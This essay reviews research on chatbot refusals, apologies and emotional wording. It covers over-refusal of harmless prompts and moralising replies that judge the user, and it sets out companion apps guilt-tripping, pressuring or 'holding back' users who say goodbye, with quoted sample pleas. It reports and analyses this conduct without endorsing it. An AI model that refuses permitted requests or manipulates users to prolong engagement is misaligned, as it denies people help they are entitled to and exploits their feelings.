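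Zheng and colleagues define a partial answer as one that seems cooperative but is "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete". It never mentions that anything is missing, yet people rated it as slightly more transparent than a refusal that openly gave its reason. They may not have noticed the omission, so part of the advantage of a partial answer could come from hiding the refusal. A version that admits to leaving something out might score lower, but the experiment didn't include one.

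The study probably also overstates the penalty for refusing. The researchers chose prompts that sound innocent unless you know the asker's motive, such as "How do vaccines work?" and a request for classic jokes. A chatbot that won't explain vaccines looks broken, whatever its tone. People would presumably be more forgiving if it declined a question that sounded dangerous.

#### Whether the user's motive matters

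Zheng and colleagues report that the motive had almost no effect on ratings, and that ratings depended most on whether the reply matched what people expected. The second finding is weaker than it sounds because people rated both their satisfaction with the reply and how well it matched their expectations about what the chatbot should share, and someone who is happy with a reply will tend to score it highly on both.

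They also say that people with a harmful motive reacted worse to refusals than people with a harmless one. For satisfaction, their own figures point the other way. The statistical model splits each rating into several effects, including one for whether the chatbot had treated the motive correctly, and only the total describes how people felt. Adding the effects together gives these averages:

| Reply | Harmless motive | Harmful motive |
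|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Partial answer | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Full answer | 5.7 | 5.4 |

Participants who imagined having a good purpose reacted worst to a blunt refusal. Those who imagined a bad purpose took it somewhat better, perhaps because they could see the reason for it. A partial answer worked equally well for both groups, which is useful because a chatbot usually can't tell them apart. However, the participants were only playing roles, and real hackers may be less accepting of a refusal.

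The experiment can't show the effect of an apology either. GPT-4o had instructions not to open several replies with the same phrase, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", so some refusals may have contained an apology and others not, with no record of which. The partial answers contained no refusal to apologise for.

### Moral and technical refusals

A chatbot can refuse on the grounds that it can't do something or that the request is wrong. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) compared the two kinds of refusal using votes from Chatbot Arena, where people put a question to two language models and pick the better reply or declare a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier, which labelled 88% of new replies correctly. The classifier then sorted the replies in 49,938 comparisons. A caveat here means a warning or limitation followed by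 an attempt to answer.

| Reply | Share of all comparisons won | Share won against a normal reply |
|---|---|---|
| Normal reply | 36% | – |
| Ethical caveat, then an answer | 38% | 27% |
| Technical caveat, then an answer | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Normal replies won only 36% of the time because nearly a third of their comparisons ended in ties. The fair baseline for the headline result of 8% is therefore 36%, not 50%, which still leaves a very large gap.

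Chatbot Arena makes refusals look worse than they would elsewhere, because a visitor who gets one refusal and one normal reply can see that an answer was possible. Someone using a single chatbot sees only the refusal and may assume that any other chatbot would have refused too. Visitors can also prefer an answer to a refusal without losing trust in the system that refused.

Many of the refusals were probably unnecessary. About 70% of those made on ethical grounds followed prompts that an automatic moderation tool did not flag, including light-hearted jokes and cheating in video games. People preferred these refusals to the other reply 7% of the time, compared with 11% for refusals of flagged prompts. When the prompt concerned illegal activity, where refusing was more justified, people preferred the refusal 15% of the time, preferred the other reply 34% of the time, and called it a tie 51%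 of the time.

People may mind ethical refusals more than technical ones because an ethical reason puts the fault on the person who asked instead of the system. Saying "I'm sorry" can't easily explain the difference, since both kinds of refusal can include it. Pasch's example of an ethical refusal is "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request", and the technical example is "I'm sorry I do not have access to real time data". But two examples don't establish how often each kind included an apology.

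Longer ethical refusals won more often, with a win rate 9 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in length. Closer similarity to the user's prompt was associated with a further 1.6 points. Pasch advises developers to avoid stock lines such as "I am sorry I cannot help with that" and to give reasons or alternatives. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it concerns length and relevance. Pasch didn't record whether refusals contained an apology, so the study gives developers no reason to delete "I'm sorry".

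Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, analysed the language of chatbot refusals and found that they tend to open apologetically and then raise the moral stakes. If the apology usually comes just before a lecture, people who dislike the lecture will seem to dislike the apology. Counting words in real conversations can't separate the two effects. An experimenter would have to write some refusals with only the apology and others with only the moralising.

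### Refusals among true and false answers

Chatbots also refuse because they don't know the answer, and then the realistic alternative may be a wrong answer. Nahar and colleagues compared refusals with wrong answers. One of their five groups saw nine true answers and nine false ones. Refusals replaced two of these answers in two groups and four in the other two. In every group, half of the remaining answers were true and half were false.

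The refusals said either "I'm unable to answer that question" or "I am unable to answer that question". In one group at each frequency, the sentence continued with one of two short reasons.

People preferred false answers to refusals by a large margin, roughly a point and a half on the five-point scale. They did notice that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones, so Nahar and colleagues suggest that people value a definite reply for its own sake. Another explanation is that mistakes didn't affect the participants, who hadn't asked the questions and weren't going to act on the answers. Someone working out a dose of medicine might prefer to hear that the chatbot doesn't know.

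#### Why reasons stopped helping

Giving a reason clearly helped with two refusals but not with four, so the researchers conclude that an explanation can excuse an occasional refusal but can't make up for repeated failures to answer.

Repetition may also have mattered. Each participant saw four refusals and so read both reasons twice, and a reason repeated word for word starts to seem formulaic. If that happened here, a stock expression of regret could lose its effect even faster because it contains less information, much as constant apologies did in Zorge's memory game. A chatbot that refuses often would probably do better to vary its reasons with the question than to repeat a polite sentence.

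Even the explained refusals slightly lowered satisfaction. People who saw two of them had an average satisfaction of 3.21 with their 18 replies, compared with 3.38 for people who saw none.

#### Refusals as a sign of caution

Nahar and colleagues found that refusals did not make the system's other answers seem more accurate. They had expected an increase because a person who sometimes says "I don't know" can seem more believable the rest of the time. The five groups did not differ in how accurate they rated the true answers or the false ones. People also did not think that a system that sometimes refused was more confident when it did answer.

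The participants were right, since the refusals had not removed the system's mistakes. Half of the remaining answers were false in every group. A chatbot that refused mainly when it was about to be wrong would deserve more trust in its other answers. Finding out whether people would notice, and how quickly, would require an experiment with such a chatbot.

The refusals also had no clear effect on people's overall opinion of the system, which they gave at the end. Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that participants were far less willing to use a chatbot again after a direct refusal. The timing probably explains much of the difference, since a refusal can annoy people at the time but hardly affect what they think of the product an hour later. Zheng's participants answered straight after each reply, while Nahar's looked back over 18 exchanges in which the system had answered at least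 14 questions.

People with a stronger need for cognitive closure, meaning a dislike of uncertainty and open questions, rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that refused. They were also worse at telling that system's true answers from its false ones. Removing refusals to please these users would expose them to errors they are less likely than others to notice.

In this experiment, the researchers kept one sentence fixed and added one clause giving a reason. They didn't test emotional wording, but their method is the closest to what is needed to test it. Someone could repeat the experiment with "I'm sorry" in place of the reason.

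### Accepting, rephrasing, arguing or leaving

Ratings are a poor guide to what people do after a refusal. Participants in Nahar's and Zheng's studies couldn't reply. Pasch left out all conversations with more than one exchange, partly because users may reword the request or try to persuade the model to comply. Excluding these conversations made the votes easier to interpret but removed the best evidence of how people respond.

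In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) collected 489,283 real pairs of a chatbot reply and the user's next message. They used a language model to sort the messages by whether the user accepted the reply by carrying on, checked it ("Are you sure?") or challenged it, for example by proposing a correction. When the reply contained something a user could check, users checked or challenged it in 28.7% of the messages.

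After refusals, users did both more often. The researchers express this as a relative risk ratio, which compares challenges with acceptances:

ratio = (challenges ÷ acceptances after refusals) / (challenges ÷ acceptances after other replies)

After adjusting for topic, length and model, the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 2.09 times as high for refusals as for ordinary replies, and the ratio of checks to acceptances was 1.83 times as high. If 20 users challenge an ordinary reply for every 100 who accept it, about 42 would challenge a refusal for every 100 who accept it. Among people seeking information, the figure for challenging rose to 2.93, while the figure for checking stayed at 1.83. A plausible explanation is that a refusal contains little for them to check but plenty to object to.

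This is good evidence that refusals lead to arguments, but it covers only part of what users do. The sample contains 2,159 refusals, a small share of the total, probably because many refusals make no claim that a user could check. It leaves out anyone who closed the window after a refusal, since they sent no further message. Rephrasing has no category of its own, and a user who asks the same thing in different words might be counted as accepting the reply. The researchers also didn't separate refusals that apologised from those that didn't.

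Users argue more in some conversations than in others. They challenged a reply 24.6 percentage points more often when they had challenged the previous one than when they had accepted it. When Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of the messages within each conversation, 18.3 points of that difference remained, so most of it came from how argumentative the conversation was overall. When a chatbot seems to provoke repeated arguments, the user may have been likely to argue anyway.

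#### Apologies and hostile replies

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, looked at apologies separately. They searched 777,453 English conversations from 2023 for hostile messages, using a list of phrases and an automatic moderation tool. With either method, users were more likely to be hostile in the message after the AI apologized. The pattern appeared in 20 of 23 models and remained when the researchers left out refusals.

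When users get angry at a chatbot that apologises, the apology may not be the cause, because chatbots mostly apologise when something has gone wrong. A user whose code has failed for the third time is likely to get an apology, and is likely to swear at the chatbot with or without one. Leaving refusals out of the analysis doesn't solve this, because apologies for mistakes remain, and these follow complaints even more closely.

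Comparing whole models gives the opposite result. Across 24 models, those that apologised more received less hostility after their replies (a correlation of −0.47). Zeng and colleagues think this is because better-trained models both apologise more and annoy people less. So an apology can be a sign of trouble in a conversation and of a better model overall, without causing either. Hostility also varied more between models in users' opening messages, before the model had said anything, so most of the variation came from who used them.

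Hostility is rare. After correcting for false alarms, Zeng and colleagues estimate that users mistreat the assistant in about 0.9% of their messages. These users were testing models and may behave worse than ordinary users. Most people who dislike a refusal presumably reword the request or give up, and researchers have measured those reactions least.

### The missing experiment

Measuring the effect of an emotional clause requires comparing refusals that differ only in that clause. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this, although one could exist in a field such as marketing. Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to design, because Li and colleagues have already separated the parts of a refusal.

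Take the user who wants an old colleague's address. Every version of the refusal could end with the same text: "I can't look up private addresses, because that could put people at risk. You could write to her through her old employer." Only the opening would differ:

| Version | Opening |
|---|---|
| Neutral | None |
| Neutral, with extra length | "I've read your message about your old colleague." |
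| Regret formula | "I'm sorry." |
| Empathic statement | "I realise you were hoping to get back in touch." |
| Self-feeling claim | "I feel terrible about this." |

The second version is included because people may like any refusal that is longer and mentions their request, as Pasch's results suggest. If people liked it as much as the empathic statement, the sympathy would have added nothing. An impersonal refusal would need a different main sentence, so it belongs in a separate comparison.

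Half of the participants should get the same five openings without the reason and the suggestion, which would make ten groups. An apology might matter a lot when nothing else softens the refusal and very little when something does.

#### What participants would do

The participants should have a task of their own and a chatbot that can reply to them. They might plan a reunion of former colleagues and receive a small payment for each person they find a way to contact. The chatbot would answer most questions normally but refuse at several fixed points, always with its assigned opening. If a participant asked again, it would refuse again in the same style. Several refusals would show whether an apology that helps the first time has become irritating by the fourth.

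The refusals tested should include both justified ones, such as withholding a home address, and mistaken ones, such as withholding a company's public phone number. User compliance isn't always good, because people who give up after a mistaken refusal miss out on help they should have received. A gentle apology harms them if it stops them from trying again. The best wording leads people to accept justified refusals and question mistaken ones.

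#### What to measure

The main outcome should be what the participant does after each refusal:

- accepts it, and perhaps takes up the suggestion
- rewords the request
- argues with the chatbot
- leaves, either for a search engine or for good

The people who sort these reactions shouldn't see the chatbot's message, because if they dislike its wording themselves, they might read more anger into users' replies.

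Researchers should test trust separately. After the refusals, the chatbot could give good and bad advice on questions where the researchers know which answers are wrong, and they could count how often participants follow each. Participants should give ratings both right after a refusal and at the end of the session, which would show whether the annoyance that Zheng and colleagues measured fades. An hour is too short to learn much about attachment, which would require an experiment lasting weeks.

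#### How many people it would take

The effect of the emotional clause is likely to be small. In Zheng's study, a reason improved satisfaction by less than a point on a seven-point scale, and a reason at least tells people something. "I'm sorry" tells them nothing new about their request. Detecting small effects takes many participants. If a share p₁ of people reword the request after one version and p₂ after another, the number needed in each group is roughly:

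n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose 30% of people reword the request after the neutral refusal. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 20% at the usual 5% threshold, researchers would need about 290 people per group. To have the same chance of detecting a fall to 25%, they would need about 1,250. Groups of about 120, as in Nahar's experiment, could reliably detect only a fall to around 15%, which would be a surprisingly large effect for a difference of two words.

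Ten groups of 1,250 people would be too expensive for most university researchers. They could start with the neutral refusal and the regret formula, which would take about 2,500 people. A company with millions of users could run the full comparison much more easily, ideally before changing how its chatbot refuses.

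## How the leading models stopped apologising when they refuse

Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 apologised in 0–4%. Anthropic's published instructions explain part of this change, but OpenAI's explain very little of it. Whether users lost anything depends on what the apology did for them and on what the newer refusals contain instead.

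### Three layers of a refusal

Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Qwen, and collected 3,200 replies. They took 132 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse what they should, and 68 from a large collection of real conversations. The prompts covered 14 kinds of harm, including violent crime, hate, privacy and self-harm. Four of the 16 models are others on the list with step-by-step reasoning switched on, so the study covers 12 different models.

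The researchers then described each reply in three layers based on pragmatics, the part of linguistics that studies what people do with words.

- **Action:** whether the model did all, part or none of what the user asked. Only the result counts, so a reply that announces a refusal and then does the task is not a refusal.
- **Reason:** whether the model gave no reason, said it lacked the ability, pointed to its developer's rules, or said the request was harmful or wrong.
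- **Wording:** whether the refusal was explicit, and which of 11 features came with it, such as an apology, a hedge, empathy, a moral judgement or an alternative.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for an old colleague's address and it replies, "I'm sorry, I can't look that up. Tracking her down like this is wrong. I could help you write to her old employer." The action is a refusal, the reason is ethical, and the wording is explicit, with an apology, a judgement of the request and an offer of other help. The coders marked a judgement only if the reply called the request itself wrong, not if it just named a sensitive subject.

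Two of the researchers coded 100 replies by hand, and GPT-5.5 then coded all 3,200. To check the model's coding against their own, they used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.93 for apologies, and a second AI coder, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with GPT-5.5 about them every time. It was 0.79 for judgements of the request and 0.61 for alternatives that the model actually carried out. The finding about apologies is therefore the most reliable in the study. The researchers also found the same result when they repeated the work with 262 prompts, about half of them new, and 13 of the models. Across all the wording features, the rates in the repeat differed from the original rates by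 an average of 3.4 percentage points.

### What the refusals contained

The models refused in 77% of cases and complied fully or partly in 21%. In most of the other 2%, a safety filter blocked the request before the model could reply. The models gave an ethical reason in 70% of refusals, no reason in 23%, the developer's rules in 6%, and a lack of ability in 1%. Nine in ten refusals were explicit, and none contained a hedge such as "I don't think I can do this". The models offered another kind of help in 55% of refusals and provided it straight away in 39%.

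These averages hide large differences between models. The table shows the percentage of each model's refusals that contained each feature:

| Model (year) | Apology | Judges the request | Empathy | Offers other help | Provides other help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 94 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 40 | 55 | 14 | 52 | 66 |
| GPT-5.3 (2026) | 4 | 61 | 7 | 85 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (2025) | 40 | 88 | 15 | 76 | 42 |
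| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 0 | 78 | 14 | 56 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 1 | 82 | 21 | 71 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 4 | 91 | 35 | 13 | 67 |
| Grok 4.20 (2026) | 25 | 78 | 11 | 56 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 0 | 10 | 4 | 40 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 61 | 72 | 20 | 52 | 45 |

The "apology" column also counts milder phrases, including "unfortunately", "I'm afraid" and "I'm sorry to hear that you're struggling", though the last expresses empathy more than regret. A rate of 0–4% means that even these phrases have nearly disappeared.

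The decline isn't universal. Grok still apologised in a quarter of its refusals in 2026, and Qwen's larger model apologised in most of its own. Llama 3.1 was already refusing without apologising in 2024.

Despite its outbursts over failed code, Gemini 2.5 Pro apologised in only 4% of its refusals. Apologising for a mistake and apologising for a refusal seem to be separate behaviours, so a developer can't assume that removing one will remove the other.

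The comparison between models is approximate because each percentage covers only the prompts that the model refused. GPT-5.3 refused 175 of the 200 prompts and Gemini only 110, so their percentages are based on different mixtures of requests. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. Above all, Li and colleagues studied the wording of refusals, not users' reactions to it, so their figures can't show whether anyone felt judged or missed the apology.

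### Apology followed by judgement

Before the leading models stopped apologising when they refused, they often followed the apology with a moral lesson. Zappavigna studied how chatbots refuse "unsafe" requests, using a method that tracks how a text expresses approval and disapproval. Despite their "contrite openings", the chatbots went on to tell users what is "important" and "not appropriate". Their refusals reduced complicated values to fixed slogans and set the chatbot against the user.

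Li and colleagues used example replies to teach GPT-5.5 their coding scheme, and several from older models fit this description. One from GPT-3.5 Turbo begins with "I'm sorry", refuses to write a violent image prompt, and adds, "It is important to use AI technology responsibly and ethically".

General statements of principle, such as "everyone deserves to be treated with respect", have since become rare in refusals by models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose apologies declined most. They appeared in about 1% of refusals by GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19% for Qwen3-32B. Refusals by the newer OpenAI and Anthropic models are more likely to include an objection to the particular request, which is less preachy but may feel more personal.

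Zappavigna's article came out in August 2025, so it describes refusals from before the apology had almost disappeared. Those refusals contained both an apology and a judgement, which makes it doubtful that the judgement replaced the apology.

### What Anthropic told Claude

Anthropic once told Claude to stop apologising. In the company's apps, every conversation starts with a system prompt, written instructions that users don't normally see. Anthropic's *System Prompts* includes those for Claude 3.5 Sonnet dated 12 July and 9 September 2024. Under both, Claude should tell users when it won't do a task "without apologizing to them", and avoid starting replies with "I'm sorry" or "I apologize". The rule about how replies start isn't limited to refusals, so it would apply to corrections too.

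The same prompts discourage openings such as "Certainly!" and "Absolutely!", which Anthropic describes as "unnecessary affirmations or filler phrases". Simon Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, wrote that parts of these prompts "clearly hint at annoying behavior" that Anthropic had tried to correct. The company probably saw the apology as another verbal tic, although the prompts give no reason for the rule.

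However, this rule can't directly explain what Li and colleagues found. They tested the models through an API, which lets programs send text to a model without going through the company's app, and Anthropic states that its system prompt updates "do not apply to the Claude API". Without the prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.7 still apologised in 40% of its refusals, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 apologised in none of its 159, so the model itself had changed.

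The most likely explanation is that Anthropic first used an instruction to suppress these apologies and later trained them away, though the training is a guess because only the instruction is on record. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) suggests reading a system prompt as a list of things the model did before its developer told it to stop. If that is right, Anthropic should drop a rule once the model no longer needs it. Its published prompt of January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.5 has no rule against apologising for a refusal, which fits this prediction. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic publishes only one version of the prompt for each current model and uses others in some chats.

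#### Refusing without a reason

In 2025, Anthropic also told its Claude 4 models not to say why they were refusing, because this "comes across as preachy and annoying". It told them to suggest an alternative if they could and otherwise keep the refusal to one or two sentences.

The worry about preaching was reasonable, because Claude often judged requests in Li and colleagues' tests. But the rule banned every reason for refusing, including harmless and informative ones, and in experiments people minded refusals less when they came with a reason. A narrower rule against calling the user's request wrong would probably have been better. The January 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 no longer contains the ban.

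Anthropic still wanted to soften refusals. In its prompts of November 2025 and January 2026, it told Claude never to use bullet points when declining to help, because the extra care "can help soften the blow". Under the prompt of 9 November 2026 (*Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5*, 2026), Claude should use "a kind, warm tone" and not lecture if it has to refuse to fill out someone's ballot. That instruction is narrow, but it describes a refusal that is warm without being apologetic.

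#### Mistakes, rudeness and feelings

Anthropic's later guidance deals more with mistakes and criticism than with refusals. In its 2025 prompts, Anthropic tells Claude to think carefully before accepting a correction, "since users sometimes make errors themselves". This addresses the tendency of chatbots to apologise to anyone who complains, a problem raised by Magnus and colleagues. Willison (2025) quotes a passage from November 2025 in which Anthropic tells Claude that it "doesn't need to apologize" to people who are needlessly rude.

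A fuller version followed on 18 January 2026, in Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), a Spanish page that gives the prompts in English. Under this version, Claude should admit its mistakes and try to fix them, but without "excessive apology" or belittling itself. The November 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 5 has nearly the same rule. The rule allows an ordinary "I'm sorry, I gave you the wrong time" but not anything like Gemini's outbursts. It also fits Zorge's finding that people tired of a computer teammate that always apologised.

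The rule is also meant to "maintain self-respect". People lose some standing when they apologise, and Anthropic writes as if Claude does too. It describes Claude as "deserving of respectful engagement" and doesn't want it to become more submissive when a user is abusive. It is unclear from the prompts whether Anthropic means this as a claim about Claude or just as a way to keep Claude's answers steady under pressure.

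The 2025 prompts were stricter about Claude claiming to have feelings. Anthropic instructed Claude to avoid "first-person phenomenological language like feeling, experiencing, being drawn to" when a user asked what it was like to be Claude. A model that follows this rule would have little reason to write "I feel terrible about this", although the rule concerns questions about Claude's nature, not apologies. The same prompts asked for a "natural, warm, and empathetic" tone in emotional conversations, so Anthropic was encouraging concern for the user's feelings while discouraging claims about Claude's own. The January 2026 prompt does not include the ban on phenomenological language.

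### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's published guidance, if anything, points the other way. The company's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, gives their default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". Yet apologies fell from 94% of refusals with GPT-4o to 40% with GPT-5 and 4% with GPT-5.3, while empathy went from 7% to 14% and back to 7%. A warm style doesn't require apologies, but nothing in that description suggests they would become so rare.

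On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it did so because its models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI dropped most of the style rules.

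"Care" is the value most relevant to the tone of a refusal. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on. This definition could justify apologising, since people normally apologise when they say no, or leaving the apology out, since a pharmacist who won't sell a drug without a prescription may simply say so.

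The reorganisation can't have caused the decline, because GPT-5.3 had almost stopped apologising months earlier. It may not change much in future either. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them "philosophically and practically similar".

OpenAI's motive is unknown, and Li and colleagues leave open whether the decline was deliberate or a side effect. The apology may have disappeared without anyone at the company setting out to remove it. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, usually with the same stock sentence, while GPT-5 gave no reason in only 23%. If OpenAI replaced the stock sentence with explanations and offers of help, the "I'm sorry" at the start of that sentence would have gone too, unless the company took care to keep it.

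### Clutter or courtesy

Many of the apologies that disappeared were formulaic. Of the refusals GPT-4o gave without a reason, 72% had identical wording: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." If a model uses the same words for nearly everything it refuses, users learn nothing about their own request from the apology. Magnus and colleagues make a similar complaint about boilerplate apologies for mistakes, which a chatbot could produce after any error.

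Llama 3.1 70B's standard refusal was "I can't assist with that request". GPT-4o's was the same, except that it began with a two-word apology. Researchers could use the two sentences to test how the apology affects users.

Li and colleagues are more worried about the loss of apologies. They think the models now protect their own face as moral authorities and let the user lose face. They also point out that the models haven't made up for the missing apology with more empathy or agreement.

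OpenAI's models support this less than they first seem to. Judgements of the request rose from 4% to 61% as apologies fell from 94% to 4%, but most of that rise came between GPT-4o and GPT-5, when the models began to give reasons. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.3, apologies fell by another 36 points and judgements rose by only 6.

Anthropic's models don't fit the idea that judgements replaced apologies. Claude Opus 3 already judged requests strongly in early 2024, when it still apologised in over 90% of refusals. From Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.6, apologies disappeared and the rate of judgements fell from 88% to 78%. Llama 3.1 rarely apologised or judged requests.

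Li and colleagues' figures for the 12 models do not support a general claim that judgement took the place of apology. If it had, models that apologise less should judge more. The correlation between apology and judgement is −0.24, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off and 0 no relationship, but it reverses to +0.28 when GPT-4o is left out. With so few models, neither number means much.

Moral judgement is a separate problem that bringing back "I'm sorry" wouldn't solve, because the chatbots Zappavigna studied apologised and still judged people. A developer could instead have the model give its reason without accusing the user, as in "I can't look up private addresses, because that could put people at risk."

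OpenAI's users may have gained from the change overall. GPT-4o typically refused with only an apology, while GPT-5.3 usually gives a reason and offers other help, and people rate refusals with either of these above a bare refusal. The gain would be smaller if users resent being judged, and votes on Chatbot Arena suggest that many people dislike moral refusals. Models could also give more partial answers, which people like even better. Zheng and colleagues found that leading models rarely give them, and that the reward models used in preference training undervalue them.

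#### When softer wording matters most

Refusals that express more empathy aren't always kinder, either. Gemini 2.5 Pro expressed the most empathy of any model in the study and also judged requests the most. Some of what the researchers coded as empathy is a gently worded accusation. When a user asked where to stab someone to cause the most damage, Claude Sonnet 3.7 apologised, refused, and urged them to see a professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. The advice may be sound, but Li and colleagues think a user could take it as a claim that they are mentally ill and start arguing.

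The case for gentler wording is strongest in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The models apologised and showed empathy more for these requests than for any other group, and judged them least, but about 40% of the refusals still presented the request as wrong. Li and colleagues cite research linking self-harm with shame, and clinical guidance that staff should avoid judging. A stock "I'm sorry" would probably do little for someone in that state, but being told their request is wrong could make them feel worse and less willing to ask anyone else for help.

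## Companion and support chatbots: emotional pleas and abrupt refusals

A refusal can be much harder on someone who confides in a chatbot every night about a bereavement than on someone who wants a colleague's address. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI sell chatbots that act as friends or partners, and many people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT for emotional support. Emotional wording can cause problems for these users when a companion uses it to keep them talking, or when a warm chatbot suddenly drops it. Researchers have run experiments on companions that plead, but most of what they know about sudden refusals comes from a few interviews.

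### Farewells on six companion apps

Some people say goodbye before they close a chat. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer companions. Farewells were more common in longer conversations. A companion app can therefore often detect when a user is about to leave.

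To see how companion apps respond to goodbyes, the researchers collected 200 replies from each of six popular apps. No real users took part, although the researchers call the goodbyes "real farewells". GPT-4o simulated a user making small talk, and after four exchanges the researchers sent a stock line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged a reply emotionally manipulative if it tried to make the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, pressed for an answer, ignored the goodbye or pretended to hold the user back.

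| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for five apps (374 of 1,000 replies) and excludes Flourish, which would lower it to 31%. Each app counts equally, however many people use it, so 37% isn't the chance that a typical user gets such a reply.

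Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that companions don't have to manipulate people who leave. They are right, but one app isn't enough evidence that the business model made the difference. The researchers also don't know whether the other companies intended these replies or the models learned them in training. Users create the characters on Character.AI, and one written as a jealous lover will probably object to a goodbye whatever the company wants.

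The most common tactic, used in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In another 21%, the chatbot implied that the user would hurt it by leaving. These replies, about 8% of all replies from the five apps, were the closest to claims that the chatbot has feelings.

### What people did after a plea to stay

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot that ran on GPT-4. An on-screen message told participants that the required time was over and asked them to say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and participants could end the conversation or continue for up to ten minutes. They didn't know that they would earn a little more for staying.

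The control group read "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day". A group that the researchers call "emotional neglect" read "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The table shows what people did next, on average:

| Jessie's reply | Messages sent | Seconds stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Control: a friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| Emotional neglect: "I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 |
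| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| Pressure to respond: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Fear of missing out: "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the friendly goodbye. The paper's summary says that such replies increased engagement "by up to 14×", a figure that belongs to the last row. It is the rise in messages divided by the control group's average:

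(3.60 − 0.23) / 0.23 ≈ 14.7

The same calculation for the needy plea gives about 3. People who read "I need you!" sent four times as many messages as the control group, but that was an average of less than one message each, and they stayed only 26 seconds longer. The needy plea had the smallest effect of the five, though it was nearly the same as that of "You're leaving already?"

The most effective reply expressed hardly any emotion. In it, Jessie announced one more thing but didn't say it, so anyone who was curious had to write back. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of withholding information than about the effect of emotional wording.

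Even the needy plea doesn't show the effect of emotion alone, because Jessie expressed a feeling and made a request together, as did the robots that begged people to leave them on. No group read a calm version of the request, such as "Please stay a little longer".

The control reply was warm, and people who read it sent almost nothing afterwards, so a chatbot can apparently respond warmly to someone who is leaving without prolonging the conversation.

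In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that its effect doesn't depend on a relationship with the chatbot. However, fifteen minutes with a new chatbot is too short to produce much attachment, and they tested only that reply. They accept that guilt might work better on people who have grown close to a companion.

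#### Curiosity, anger, guilt and politeness

Participants also rated how they had felt just after reading Jessie's reply. The researchers used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect a particular feeling accounts for.

- **Curiosity** explained part of the effect of "one more thing" on messages, words and time. The needy plea showed the reverse pattern, and the researchers suggest that its neediness put people off.
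- **Anger** explained some of the extra messages and words in all five groups but none of the extra time, which fits people sending a short protest and leaving.
- **Guilt** explained nothing, perhaps because people had only just met Jessie.
- **Enjoyment** explained nothing either, so people don't seem to have stayed because they were having fun.

These results are weaker evidence than the differences between the groups because people rated their feelings after they had stayed or left, and some may have inferred their feelings from that choice.

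The evidence about politeness comes from the researchers' reading of 250 conversations in which someone had answered one of the manipulative replies. Of those who answered the needy plea, 54% were polite, 21% pushed back and 2% seemed curious. One person told Jessie "You take care of yourself too", while another wrote "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

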